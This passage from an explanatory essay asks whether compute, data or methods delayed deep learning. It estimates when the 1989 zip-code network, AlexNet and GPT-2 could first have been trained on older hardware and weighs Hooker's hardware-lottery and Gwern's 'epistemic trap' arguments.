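Karpathy also trained the old network on about seven times as much data, 50,000 digits, for 100 passes without changing the method. The error rate fell from 4.09% to 2.74%. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) gives a rule of thumb that ten times as many training examples roughly halve the error, which would predict a slightly larger drop. When he also used the modern methods, the error rate fell to 1.25%.

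He concluded that a larger dataset would have been an effective way to improve the system in 1989, and that it would have meant paying people to label digits but would not have slowed down reading them. Training, however, would have slowed. A hundred passes through 50,000 digits is 5 million presentations, 30 times as many as in the original run, and would have taken about three months on the SUN-4/260. A laboratory that wanted to keep its three-day runs would have needed a machine 30 times faster.

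LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs recalled that as their programs improved, they realised they were "starved for training data". They got the data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which released large sets of digits written by census workers and high-school students. The group reshuffled these to make MNIST.

### A bigger computer

Karpathy thought that someone sent back to 1989 with his knowledge would eventually have needed a bigger computer, because once the easy improvements ran out, further ones would have required a larger network. He did not train a larger network to check this.

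The Bell Labs group's next step supports him only in part. In their second 1989 paper, they removed about three-quarters of the zip-code network's free parameters, leaving 2,578. They believed that a network with fewer parameters was more likely to do well on new images, as long as it kept enough capacity for the task. The smaller network misread 3.4% of a test set that included 700 printed digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, of which it misread about 4.6%, a little better than before. The researchers blamed about half the errors on badly separated digits and another quarter on wrong labels, and a larger network would have fixed neither problem.

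This smaller network applied each weight at more places in the image, so it had 98,442 connections, about one and a half times as many as the first. It also trained on more digits for more passes. The run took nearly three times as many multiply-adds, but on a newer workstation it also lasted three days.

Larger networks became worthwhile when the group had MNIST's 60,000 training digits. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues compared several generations of their convolutional networks on it:

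| Network | Free parameters | Multiply-adds or connections per image | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 1 | about 3,000 | 100,000 | 1.7% |
| LeNet 4 | about 17,000 | 260,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet 5 | about 60,000 | 340,000 | 0.9% |

The Bell Labs group had chosen LeNet 1's size to suit the postal digits, and found that it was too small to make full use of MNIST. LeNet 5's result also benefited from distorted copies of the training images, made by shifting, scaling, rotating and skewing them. Bell Labs was therefore using the technique that helped Karpathy most within about six years, so some of the ideas from the thirty-three-year gap came early in it.

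This evidence best fits the view that compute was one of several constraints. In 1989 the zip-code network lacked examples and ways to prevent overfitting. Once the group had both, it could use a larger network, which needed more compute to train.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Karpathy barely explored using more compute to train a very large network by the old method. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, had done this twelve years earlier. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), they asked why nobody had simply trained a really big ordinary network on MNIST. By "ordinary" they meant a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, without the shared filters of a convolutional network.

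Many researchers believed that neural networks with many layers did not train well. Backpropagation sends its corrections down from the top layer, and they tend to shrink at each step, so the lower layers hardly change. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that deep networks might only need more training time. The training would have taken weeks or months on the processors of 2010, so they used a graphics card, the GTX 280, which ran the network about 40 times faster.

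"Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) reports results from networks trained with plain backpropagation, small random starting weights and the old S-shaped activation function. Before every pass, the researchers distorted all 60,000 training digits anew by rotating, stretching and slanting them and adding an irregular warp that imitates small hand-muscle movements. Their largest network had 12.11 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35%, the lowest error rate published until then.

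A smaller network in the series, with 1.34 million weights, trained for 23.4 hours and misread 49 digits. The largest, with nine times as many weights and five times as much training time, made 14 fewer errors, a reduction of a bit more than a quarter. Shape also mattered, because a network with nine equal hidden layers and 8.86 million weights made 44 errors, more than a network with four hidden layers and 6.69 million weights. But the nine-layer network did train, so the belief that deep networks of this kind could not be trained was wrong, at least for this problem. Two of the four faults on Hinton's list, bad starting weights and the wrong function in each unit, evidently did not prevent these networks from working.

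Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their run was out of reach in 1989. They put it at more than 10^15 weight updates, against about 10^10 in the zip-code run if each connection counts as one update. At that ratio, the SUN-4/260 would have needed nearly eight centuries. An ordinary computer of the late 1990s would also have been too slow. The run would have taken about six months on a single processor core of 2010, and they estimated that cores were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, so it would have taken roughly ten years or more then.

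Not all of their method was old, though. The irregular warp came from work published in 2003, and they credited the distortions with preventing overfitting. By their figures, a full run took more than a thousand passes, or at least 60 million distorted digits. More computing power could therefore make up for limited data, because the computer generated the examples as well as training on them. This works for handwriting because people know roughly how one person's 4 differs from another's, but it would be much harder to make a new photograph of a leopard from an old one.

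In 2003 a convolutional network with the same kind of distortion had misread 40 of the 10,000 digits. The difference of five digits is within the variation expected from chance, about six either way. So researchers could reach an error rate of roughly 0.4% by building knowledge about images into the network or by using a far larger network without it. In terms of the substitution formula, compute and ideas were fairly good substitutes on this problem once there was enough compute.

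There was little room left for improvement on MNIST, as the Bell Labs group behind the dataset had estimated human error at about 0.2%. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported an error rate of 0.31% from combining several plain networks. By 2020 the best result was 0.18%, according to *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020), a study of errors in reading ballot papers.

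The 2010 result came three years after Nvidia released CUDA, a language that made its graphics cards much easier to program. This timing fits the idea that researchers run such tests soon after they can. Before CUDA, programmers had to write their calculations as graphics operations, and the few groups that ran neural networks this way got only modest speed-ups.

But a shortage of compute does not fully explain the earlier neglect of large networks. In the mid-1990s LeCun, Jackel and colleagues trained a fully connected network on a supercomputer called MUSIC. Their best version had about 123,000 weights, a hundredth of what Cireşan's group would use, and an error rate of 1.6%. MUSIC may well have been too slow for anything much larger. The researchers also had little reason to try, because by the theory they relied on, even this network had far too many weights for 60,000 examples. They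 wrote that its fairly low error rate remained "somewhat of a mystery".

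## Whether AlexNet could have been trained years earlier

AlexNet sorted colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 categories, whereas the networks that read zip codes and MNIST digits sorted tiny grey images into ten. People who think deep learning had to wait for faster computers are usually thinking of AlexNet, and its creators published enough detail for others to work out which earlier machines could have trained it.

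### The network and its training run

AlexNet has eight layers of weights, five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The first convolutional layer slides 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, across the photograph in steps of four pixels, and the other four apply further filters to the results. The network has 650,000 units and 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many weights as LeNet 5. The first fully connected layer holds most of the weights, and no convolutional layer holds more than 1% of them. Even so, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that removing any one convolutional layer made the results worse.

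AlexNet did not fit into the 3 gigabytes of memory on a GTX 580, an Nvidia gaming card, so Krizhevsky put half of it on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days, for about 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled photographs.

A single network of the standard design had an error of 18.2% by the contest's measure, so one training run was enough to beat the runner-up, at 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks. Five had the standard design and together had an error of 16.4%. Adding the other two, which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million photographs, lowered the error to 15.3%.

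OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI systems, puts the work of passing one photograph through AlexNet at about 0.75 billion multiply-adds. Counted in the same way as the zip-code run, the training took

1.2 million photographs × 90 passes × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 490 quadrillion FLOP.

OpenAI gives the total as 470 quadrillion FLOP, probably because it rounded the figures it printed. It also checked the total against the hardware. Two GTX 580s, each rated at 1.58 trillion FLOP/s and running at a third of that speed for five and a half days, do about 500 quadrillion FLOP. The figure of 1.42 billion FLOP per photograph in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) gives 460 quadrillion. The chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning rounds up to a billion multiply-adds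 per photograph and gets 650 quadrillion. These differences hardly matter for dating when AlexNet could have been trained, because computers usually doubled in speed within about two years.

Training AlexNet took about seven million times as much computation as training the 1989 zip-code network. The SUN-4/260 workstation that trained the 1989 network would have needed about 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

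Before 2010, nobody in the field trained anything on AlexNet's scale. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated the training compute of 19 notable systems from 1952 to 2010. Training compute doubled about every 21 months and reached roughly 200 trillion FLOP by 2010. AlexNet used over 2,000 times as much, a level that notable systems would have reached around 2030 at the earlier rate.

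But this trend shows how much computation researchers used, which was far less than the largest machines could do. The fastest computer in about 1997 ran at a trillion FLOP/s and could have done 200 trillion FLOP in just over three minutes. OpenAI found a similar trend up to 2012 and attributed it to both technical limits and researchers' willingness to spend.

### Neural networks on graphics cards before AlexNet

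To calculate one layer of a neural network, a computer multiplies a grid of weights by a list of inputs. If it handles many examples together, it multiplies one grid by another, which is called matrix multiplication. The products do not depend on each other, so a chip with many small processors can calculate many of them at once. Graphics cards have many small processors because they were designed to colour many pixels at once.

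In 2004, Oh and Jung's *GPU implementation of neural networks* described how they arranged a network's sums as one matrix multiplication and ran it on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro. Their program, which finds text in pictures, ran 20 times faster. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) reported that a graphics card trained a small two-layer network more than three times as fast as a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reported a speed-up of about four for convolutional networks, achieved by rewriting each convolution as a matrix multiplication. Researchers could also have gained a factor of four by waiting about four years for a faster ordinary processor, so these results gave them little reason to switch to graphics cards.

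The gains became much larger after Nvidia released CUDA in 2007. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford trained networks with up to 100 million weights on a GTX 280, at up to 72.6 times the speed of an ordinary processor. These were deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled examples, and the largest had more weights than AlexNet. The same year, Scherer and Behnke reported about a hundredfold speed-up for convolutional networks in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*. They wrote that ordinary processors could not cope with training on large sets of high-resolution images and that graphics cards now made it possible, which is roughly what AlexNet did three years later.

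Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser on Nvidia cards in 2009, and the results surprised him. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy the cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one and was refused. Few people followed his advice at first. Downloads of Nvidia's CUDA software peaked in 2009 and fell for the next three years.

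In 2011 Cireşan's group at IDSIA moved from the plain networks they had used for digits to convolutional networks, which they trained on graphics cards about 60 times as fast as on a processor. They won four image contests in 2011 and 2012. Hsu (2025), in the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, explains that these contests used smaller datasets and did not change computer vision. AlexNet's creators acknowledged that the way they split their network resembled the IDSIA group's design. AlexNet was therefore not the first convolutional network to win a contest using graphics cards, but it was much larger and learned from far more photographs.

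### Dividing the run by the speed of older machines

The simplest way to estimate when AlexNet could first have been trained is to divide the 470 quadrillion FLOP its training took by the speed of older machines. The CM-2, a 1987 Connection Machine, could do about 2.5 billion FLOP/s. The largest supercomputers reached tens of billions in about 1993, and ASCI Red was the first to pass a trillion, in about 1997.

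OpenAI assumes from experience that neural networks run at about 33% of a graphics card's rated speed and 17% of an ordinary processor's. The last column of the table applies 33% to the graphics cards and 17% to everything else.

| Machine | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Time at full speed | Time at a realistic speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-2, 1987 | 2.5 billion | 6 years | 35 years |
| A very large supercomputer, about 1993 | 60 billion | 91 days | 1.5 years |
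| The fastest supercomputer, about 1997 | 1 trillion | 5 days | 32 days |
| Four-core desktop processor, about 2012 | 0.2 trillion | 27 days | 160 days |
| Two GTX 580s, as used in 2012 | 3.2 trillion | 1.7 days | 5 days |

The 17% is a guess for supercomputers and may be too high, because they split their work among hundreds or thousands of processors that have to exchange results. AlexNet adjusted its weights after every 128 photographs, or about 840,000 times during training. If many processors share each group of 128, they must combine their corrections to 60 million weights, about 240 megabytes of data, at each adjustment. In the 32-day run, they would have had to do this about every three seconds. A supercomputer of 1997 could probably have managed it, but only with careful programming.

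The same division gives estimates for earlier graphics cards. The 8800 GTX, on sale when CUDA came out, had a bit less than a quarter of the GTX 580's rated speed, and the GTX 280 of 2008 had about half. Two GTX 280s would therefore have taken about 11 days to train AlexNet, and two 8800 GTXs about 25.

Memory was a harder limit than speed. AlexNet used about 2 gigabytes on each of its two cards, while a GTX 280 had 1 gigabyte and an 8800 GTX had 0.75. A group in 2008 would have had to divide the network among at least four GTX 280s or six 8800s. The GTX 580s could read each other's memory directly, but older cards had to exchange data through the computer's main memory, so each further division would have slowed training.

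The group could also have settled for a smaller network. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained a version on a single card with half as many filters in most convolutional layers, and its error was only 1.2 points higher. That network would still have beaten the 2012 runner-up comfortably.

### Trial runs

A single training run is enough only for someone who already knows the right design. Hsu writes that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom. He had time for at most about 60 full runs, and probably did fewer because he could test some ideas on smaller networks.

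If 60 runs are a fair upper limit, the project took up to 28 quintillion (28,000 quadrillion) FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed about five years for this at 17% of its rated speed. By about 2000, the largest supercomputers were five times faster and could have done it in a year. Nobody had shown that a network of this kind would work, so it is hard to imagine anyone persuading a government to give a graduate student's image classification project one of its best computers for a year.

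With better methods, a network could have reached AlexNet's accuracy earlier. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 a network could match that accuracy with 44 times less training compute. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many FLOP in each pass. The original AlexNet run was also longer than necessary, since it reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes.

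If training took 44 times less computation, a 1993 supercomputer rated at 60 billion FLOP/s could have matched AlexNet in about 12 days at a realistic speed, and the CM-2 in about ten months. But Hernandez and Brown attribute the saving partly to architecture search, in which a computer automatically tries many network designs, and researchers in 1993 would not have had enough computing power for that search.

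With worse methods, training AlexNet would have become practical later. AlexNet used rectified linear units, and in a test on small images a network with the older S-shaped function took six times as many steps to reach the same training error. If the ratio held for the full network, the 1997 supercomputer would have needed about six months for one run.

### What a run would have cost

According to Moravec's price history, 1 MIPS cost about $1,000 in 1990. Finishing AlexNet's run within a year takes about 15 billion FLOP/s, or 15,000 MIPS counting one instruction as one FLOP. The hardware would have cost about $15 million in 1990 if it ran at full speed, and nearly $90 million at 17% of full speed. At the early-1980s price of $100,000 per MIPS, it would have cost $1.5 billion even at full speed. These rough estimates are probably too low, because older computers often needed several instructions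 for one floating-point operation.

By 1998 a single program could use 500 MIPS on a desktop computer. If each computer cost $2,000, the year-long run at 17% would have taken about 175 of them, or $350,000, which a well-funded laboratory could have paid. But the computers would have had to work as one machine, with about 37 seconds for each adjustment of the weights. Exchanging the 240 megabytes of corrections would have taken at least 20 of those seconds on a fast office network of the time, and more than three minutes on an older, slower one.

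Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each when they came out. Training it as fast in 1990 would have required about a billion dollars of hardware. The price of that much computing power fell about a millionfold over the next 22 years, and most university groups could not have afforded it until the last four or five years of that period.

### The other ingredients

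AlexNet also depended on methods and data, which became available at very different times. In the table, each method has the date of the publication that Krizhevsky and his colleagues relied on, though some of the ideas are older.

| Ingredient | Available from | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 | The basic design |
| Shifted or distorted copies of training images | Mid-1990s, for digits | Without shifted and mirrored copies, overfitting would have forced a much smaller network |
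| CUDA | 2007 | Made graphics cards practical to program |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 1.2 million labelled photographs for the contest |
| Rectified linear units | 2010 | About six times faster learning in a small test |
| GTX 580 | 2010 | Enough speed and memory for the network on two cards |
| Dropout | 2012 | Without it the network overfitted badly, though it doubled the number of training steps |
| Scaling each unit's output by its neighbours' activity | 2012, with a similar method in 2009 | 1.2 points off the error |

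The scaling method was not essential, and neither was letting neighbouring units pool overlapping areas of the picture, which took 0.3 points off the error. Without either of them, and with the smaller single-card network, the error would have been around 21% if the effects simply add up, still five points better than the runner-up. The network did need a large number of labelled photographs and some defence against overfitting.

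The photographs came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who began the ImageNet project at Princeton. Her earlier collection, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images in 101 categories, and she had checked them herself over a few months. For ImageNet she took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and planned to find candidate pictures with Google's image search and pay students to check them. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. She then heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay. Using it, the team finished 14 million images in about two years, with three people checking each one.

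Many colleagues thought the ImageNet project was a mistake, because they did not expect the methods of the day to benefit from so many images. For a while they seemed to be right. Support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 winner.

Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained AlexNet in the early 1990s even if he had built a big enough supercomputer, because he would have lacked the images. This is persuasive for the early 1990s, when there was no web full of photographs to search, but less so for the early 2000s. AlexNet's contest run used only 1.2 million of ImageNet's 14 million images. If 14 million would have taken Li's students 18 years, 1.2 million would have taken about a year and a half. Google's image search opened in 2001, so a determined group might have collected enough images by 2003. The histories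 record no such attempt, and training a network that could make use of so many images would have required a supercomputer.

### The earliest plausible year

How early AlexNet could have come depends on what one supposes people to have had already.

| What one assumes | Earliest plausible year |
|---|---|
| The methods and photographs of 2012, a very large supercomputer, one run at full speed | About 1993 |
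| The same, with the fastest supercomputer at a realistic speed and a run of about a month | About 1997 |
| The same, with a year of trial runs | About 2000 |
| The methods of 2012, a supercomputer, and photographs from a web search that students label | About 2003 |
| The methods and photographs of 2012, and several gaming cards | About 2008 |
| ImageNet when it really appeared, the methods of 2012, and gaming cards | About 2010 |
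| Every ingredient when it really appeared | 2012 |

I would not put much weight on the dates before 2008 as real possibilities, because they require someone to spend millions of dollars on an approach that most experts had given up. They do show that raw speed stopped being an absolute barrier in the late 1990s, though for an ordinary university group it remained one until about 2008. A shortage of photographs then delayed the field for perhaps a year or two, and by 2011 it mostly just needed someone to try. Hsu credits Sutskever with persuading Krizhevsky to do so.

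### The hardware lottery

Hooker instead attributes the delay to what she calls the "hardware lottery", which an idea wins by suiting the available machines, whether or not it is better than its rivals. She considers neural networks the clearest case of an idea that lost for decades. An ordinary processor carries out complicated instructions one after another and fetches its data from memory through a single narrow channel, a limit called the von Neumann bottleneck. Matrix multiplication needs a great deal of data and very simple arithmetic, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. On Hooker's account, neural networks kept losing until researchers started using graphics cards.

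She is right that ordinary processors were a poor match. Dive into Deep Learning compares a GTX 580 graphics card with a four-core processor of the same period. The card had about eight times the speed, at 1.6 trillion FLOP/s against 0.2 trillion, and nearly ten times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Under OpenAI's assumptions, neural networks also used about twice as large a share of the card's speed as of the processor's, which makes the real advantage about sixteenfold. Many groups compared their cards with a single processor core, which raises the advantage to about 64-fold, close to the speed-ups of 60 to 70 that researchers reported.

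A factor of 16 is four doublings, or seven to eight years of ordinary progress if computers double in speed every 21 to 24 months. Other things being equal, AlexNet might have come that much earlier if cheap chips suited to matrix multiplication had existed all along. Seven or eight years is only about a third of the 23 years between LeCun's convolutional network and AlexNet.

Hooker's claim that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers on ordinary processors is too strong. IDSIA's largest digit network would have taken about six months on one core, and AlexNet about five months on a four-core machine. Those times are impractical, but a group with twenty such machines and a way to link them could have cut them to weeks.

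If a poor match between chips and networks was the main obstacle, neural networks should have done much better on machines that suited them, and several such machines existed. Vector supercomputers, on sale since the 1970s, apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at a time, and matrix multiplication is one of the things they do best. Parallel supercomputers divide the work over many processors, as MUSIC did for the Bell Labs group.

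Some engineers built hardware for neural networks. Speech researchers in Berkeley designed the Ring Array Processor to train them, though Hooker lists it among machines that favoured logic programming. Bell Labs developed the 1991 analog neural network chip, which Hooker calls promising, and LeCun's group there used it to read characters.

None of these machines produced anything like AlexNet, and the earlier calculations suggest why. The CM-2 was well suited to the matrix arithmetic, but the calculation would have taken it six years at full speed. The Bell Labs researchers had only MNIST to train on, and their best network for it did not need a supercomputer. Hardware therefore had to be fast as well as suitable, and researchers had little use for more speed until they had more data. Between 1997 and 2009, speed would no longer have ruled out training a very large convolutional network on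 a supercomputer, but I know of no attempt to do so, so it is unclear what would have happened.

A weaker version of Hooker's argument, about price, holds up better. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote in 2005 that building dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". Ordinary processors improved so quickly that a special chip was out of date soon after its designers finished it. Graphics cards avoided this problem because millions of people bought them to play games, which paid for a new and faster generation every year or two. As a result, a student with a thousand dollars could buy computing power that only a government could have owned in 1997.

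Graphics cards may also have given neural networks an advantage over other methods. Steinkraus and colleagues judged that support vector machines used memory in a way that made them unsuitable for the graphics cards of 2005. This advantage was short-lived, since another group had support vector machines running on graphics cards by 2008.

Without graphics cards, a student with two desktop processors might not have been able to train AlexNet until about 2020. But large companies had other ways to get compute. In 2012, Google trained its cat-finding network on 16,000 processor cores, which on paper could have done AlexNet's whole calculation in about an hour, assuming a realistic 17% of full speed.

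## Whether supercomputers of 2005 could have trained a language model

A large supercomputer could have trained AlexNet more than a decade before 2012, given the methods and photographs. Using a similar calculation, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in the 2023 essay *Why Didn't We Get GPT-2 in 2005?* that the fastest computer of 2005 could have trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, in about six weeks.

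A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2, which has 1.542 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and it answered some questions without any training for that task.

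The computer in Dynomight's argument is BlueGene/L, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It came first in TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), a ranking of supercomputers, with a speed of 280.6 trillion FLOP/s. Dynomight took GPT-2's training run to be about 10^21 FLOP, so

10^21 FLOP ÷ 280.6 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 3.56 million seconds, or 41 days.

### How much calculation GPT-2 took

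OpenAI did not publish the total, and Dynomight chose 10^21 as a round number among estimates that differ thirteenfold.

The lowest estimate, Dynomight's 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, comes from a formula. Each parameter takes part in about one multiply-add per token, so training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, counted in the same way as the zip-code run. The estimate implies a single pass through about 21 billion tokens, although GPT-2's training made several passes. The token count may be too high, since at about four characters per token, 40 gigabytes of English text would hold only 10 billion.

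The highest estimate for GPT-2, 2.5 × 10^21, is a figure for another model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.52 × 10^21 for a Gopher-family model with 1.4 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's size, trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives the same total. GPT-2 would have needed that much only if it had gone through its text between 14 and 30 times. Sevilla and colleagues also give 2.5 × 10^21 for GPT-2, but Dynomight could not work out how they got it.

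Other estimates start from the hardware. Dynomight mentions an unsupported claim that GPT-2 trained for two days on 256 of Google's TPUv3 chips, which would be about 8 × 10^20 FLOP if each chip averaged 18 trillion FLOP/s. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) reports, citing GPT-2's creators, that the run took a week on 32 chips. That is less than half the chip time, and at the same speed per chip it would be about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

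The last column of the table uses OpenAI's assumption that neural networks reach 17% of an ordinary processor's rated speed. BlueGene/L was rated at 367 trillion FLOP/s, so this gives 62 trillion.

| Estimate | FLOP | Days at 280.6 trillion FLOP/s | Days at 62 trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, one pass | 1.9 × 10^20 | 8 | 35 |
| 32 chips for a week | 3.5 × 10^20 | 14 | 65 |
| 256 chips for two days | 8 × 10^20 | 33 | 148 |
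| Dynomight's round number | 10^21 | 41 | 186 |
| Gopher-family model | 2.5 × 10^21 | 103 | 464 |

The second row has the best evidence behind it, so the run would probably have taken somewhere between two weeks and a few months.

### What the division leaves out

The 17% may be too low for this machine. The 280.6 trillion FLOP/s comes from Linpack, which, like training a language model, consists mostly of matrix multiplication. In 2006 a quantum chemistry program ran on BlueGene/L at 207 trillion FLOP/s, more than half the rated speed. But programs that fast take specialists a long time to write, and nobody had written one for neural networks.

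The small memory of each processor would have made the programming harder. BlueGene/L's 131,072 processors worked in pairs, and each pair had half a gigabyte of memory. GPT-2's weights fill about 6 gigabytes, and training needs around four times that, because the computer also stores a correction and two running records for every weight. One copy of the model would therefore have needed at least 50 pairs of processors, before counting intermediate results. The machine's total memory of about 33 terabytes was plenty, but the programmers would have had to split the network into many small pieces without the software that now does this.

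Finding good text would have been harder than finding enough of it. Radford and colleagues found that much of a general web archive was unintelligible, so they used only pages linked to on Reddit, a discussion site, in posts with a score of at least three. This gave them millions of human judgements for free. Nobody could have used that filter in 2005, because Reddit had only just opened. OpenWebText2, a later imitation of the collection, starts with Reddit posts from that year. Search engines already covered billions of pages, though, and a search company could have used its own rankings to pick out 8 million good ones. One reader of Dynomight's essay still doubted that anyone could have gathered enough text.

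The methods were much further away. The transformer dates from 2017, and GPT-2 also used techniques from 2015 and 2016 for splitting text into tokens and for keeping the numbers inside a deep network in a stable range. A group in 2005 would probably have used the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM ranges from 8-fold to 77-fold, which would lengthen the 41 days to between 11 months and nearly nine years.

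Newer methods shorten the run just as much. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's report that a model with a higher average score than GPT-2 now trains in about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. An H100 has a rated speed of about a quadrillion FLOP/s, so the run takes at most 9 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than four days on BlueGene/L. Whether the hardware of 2005 was enough therefore depends heavily on which year's knowledge we assume its users had.

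Researchers would also have needed more than one training run. Strubell and colleagues studied the records of a language-processing project that used 4,789 runs over six months, which together took about 2,000 times the computation of a single run. At that ratio, developing GPT-2 would have occupied BlueGene/L for more than 220 years. Most trials can use smaller models, so the ratio exaggerates the problem, but even ten full-size runs would have taken over a year.

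Dynomight puts the price of BlueGene/L at $290 million. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002) shows that this sum paid for two supercomputers, both meant for work on the US nuclear stockpile. Even if BlueGene/L had cost the full $290 million and lasted five years, 41 days on it would have cost about $6.5 million. The electricity would have cost about $170,000 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Strubell and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's actual run would have cost between $12,902 and $43,008 at 2019 cloud prices.

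### Running a model on an old computer

Training a language model takes far more computation than running one. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text, and there may be billions of those. So although hobbyists have run small modern language models on home computers that are decades old, this doesn't show that the hardware of the time could have trained them.

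The SUN-4/260 workstation used in the zip-code experiment ran at about 250,000 FLOP/s. It could have produced five tokens a second with a tiny language model of 25,000 parameters, but training that model on a billion tokens would have taken about 19 years. Modern chess programs run on old computers call for similar caution, since their designers usually tuned them on much faster machines.

### Sixteen million gaming cards

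Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, did a larger version of the same exercise for 2012. It estimated the largest training run possible with the GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet, if cost did not matter. It used a simulator that estimates how much time the cards would lose exchanging data. The largest three-month run that kept the cards above 80% of their achievable speed was 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That run would have taken 16 million cards, or roughly $5 billion at about $300 each.

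Epoch AI guessed some of the inputs, including network delays, and the price covers only the cards. At 244 watts each, 16 million cards would have drawn nearly 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the chips that trained GPT-4 cost about $400 million. The 2012 run would have been physically possible, but no one would have paid for it without a very good reason to expect it to produce GPT-4.

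GPT-2 took 10^21 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the simulation's 10^26, so about 160 cards could have trained it in three months. The cards would have cost around $48,000, close to the upper estimate for the cost of the real run in 2019. So from 2012 on, the price of the final training run can't explain why there was no GPT-2.

### A run of unknown value

Dynomight's own explanation is that nobody knew the training run was worth doing. The essay imagines people rebuilding the technology of 2005 a thousand years after civilisation collapses. They remember nothing about language models except that 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a useful one on large amounts of text. Dynomight thinks they would probably build one sooner than we did, because they would know it was possible even though they wouldn't know how to do it.

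The essay contrasts this with the moon landing. In 1961 American engineers knew the physics of reaching the moon, and the government wanted to get there, so a huge investment made sense. Around 2000, researchers did not know how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be.

Cheaper compute lets people try ideas that will probably fail, and the few successes attract more researchers and money. As a hypothetical example, a run that costs $6.5 million and has one chance in a thousand of working is worth doing only if success would bring more than $6.5 billion. A $100 experiment with the same chance needs a payoff of only $100,000.

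Language models did advance this way, in what Dynomight calls "little hops". Strubell and colleagues estimated what some of the final training runs would have cost on rented machines:

| System | Hardware and time | Cloud price |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, smaller version, 2017 | 8 GPUs, 12 hours | $41–$140 |
| Transformer, larger version, 2017 | 8 GPUs, 3.5 days | $289–$981 |
| ELMo, 2018 | 3 GPUs, 2 weeks | $433–$1,472 |
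| BERT, smaller version, 2018 | 16 TPU chips, 4 days | $2,074–$6,912 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 32 TPU chips, 1 week | $12,902–$43,008 |

Each step cost at most about seven times as much as the one before, and each group could point to earlier results when it asked for more money. ELMo used LSTMs, so the systems do not form a single line of descent, and the prices exclude trial runs.

### Gwern's trap

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, makes a stronger claim in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a 2019 draft. He argues that with the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive neural networks on supercomputers years earlier, and that these results would have justified further spending. But finding those techniques required running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, which nobody would pay for without an earlier success. So the field had to wait until computing was cheap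 enough for people with almost no funding to fail repeatedly.

Gwern adds that the competition was bound to mislead people. When computers are weak and data scarce, a researcher can always do better by building human knowledge into a program. General methods such as neural networks look worst at that stage, so they get little funding, which keeps them looking useless. Meanwhile hardware keeps improving unnoticed, until a single graphics card is enough for them to beat the best rival. He calls this an "epistemic trap".

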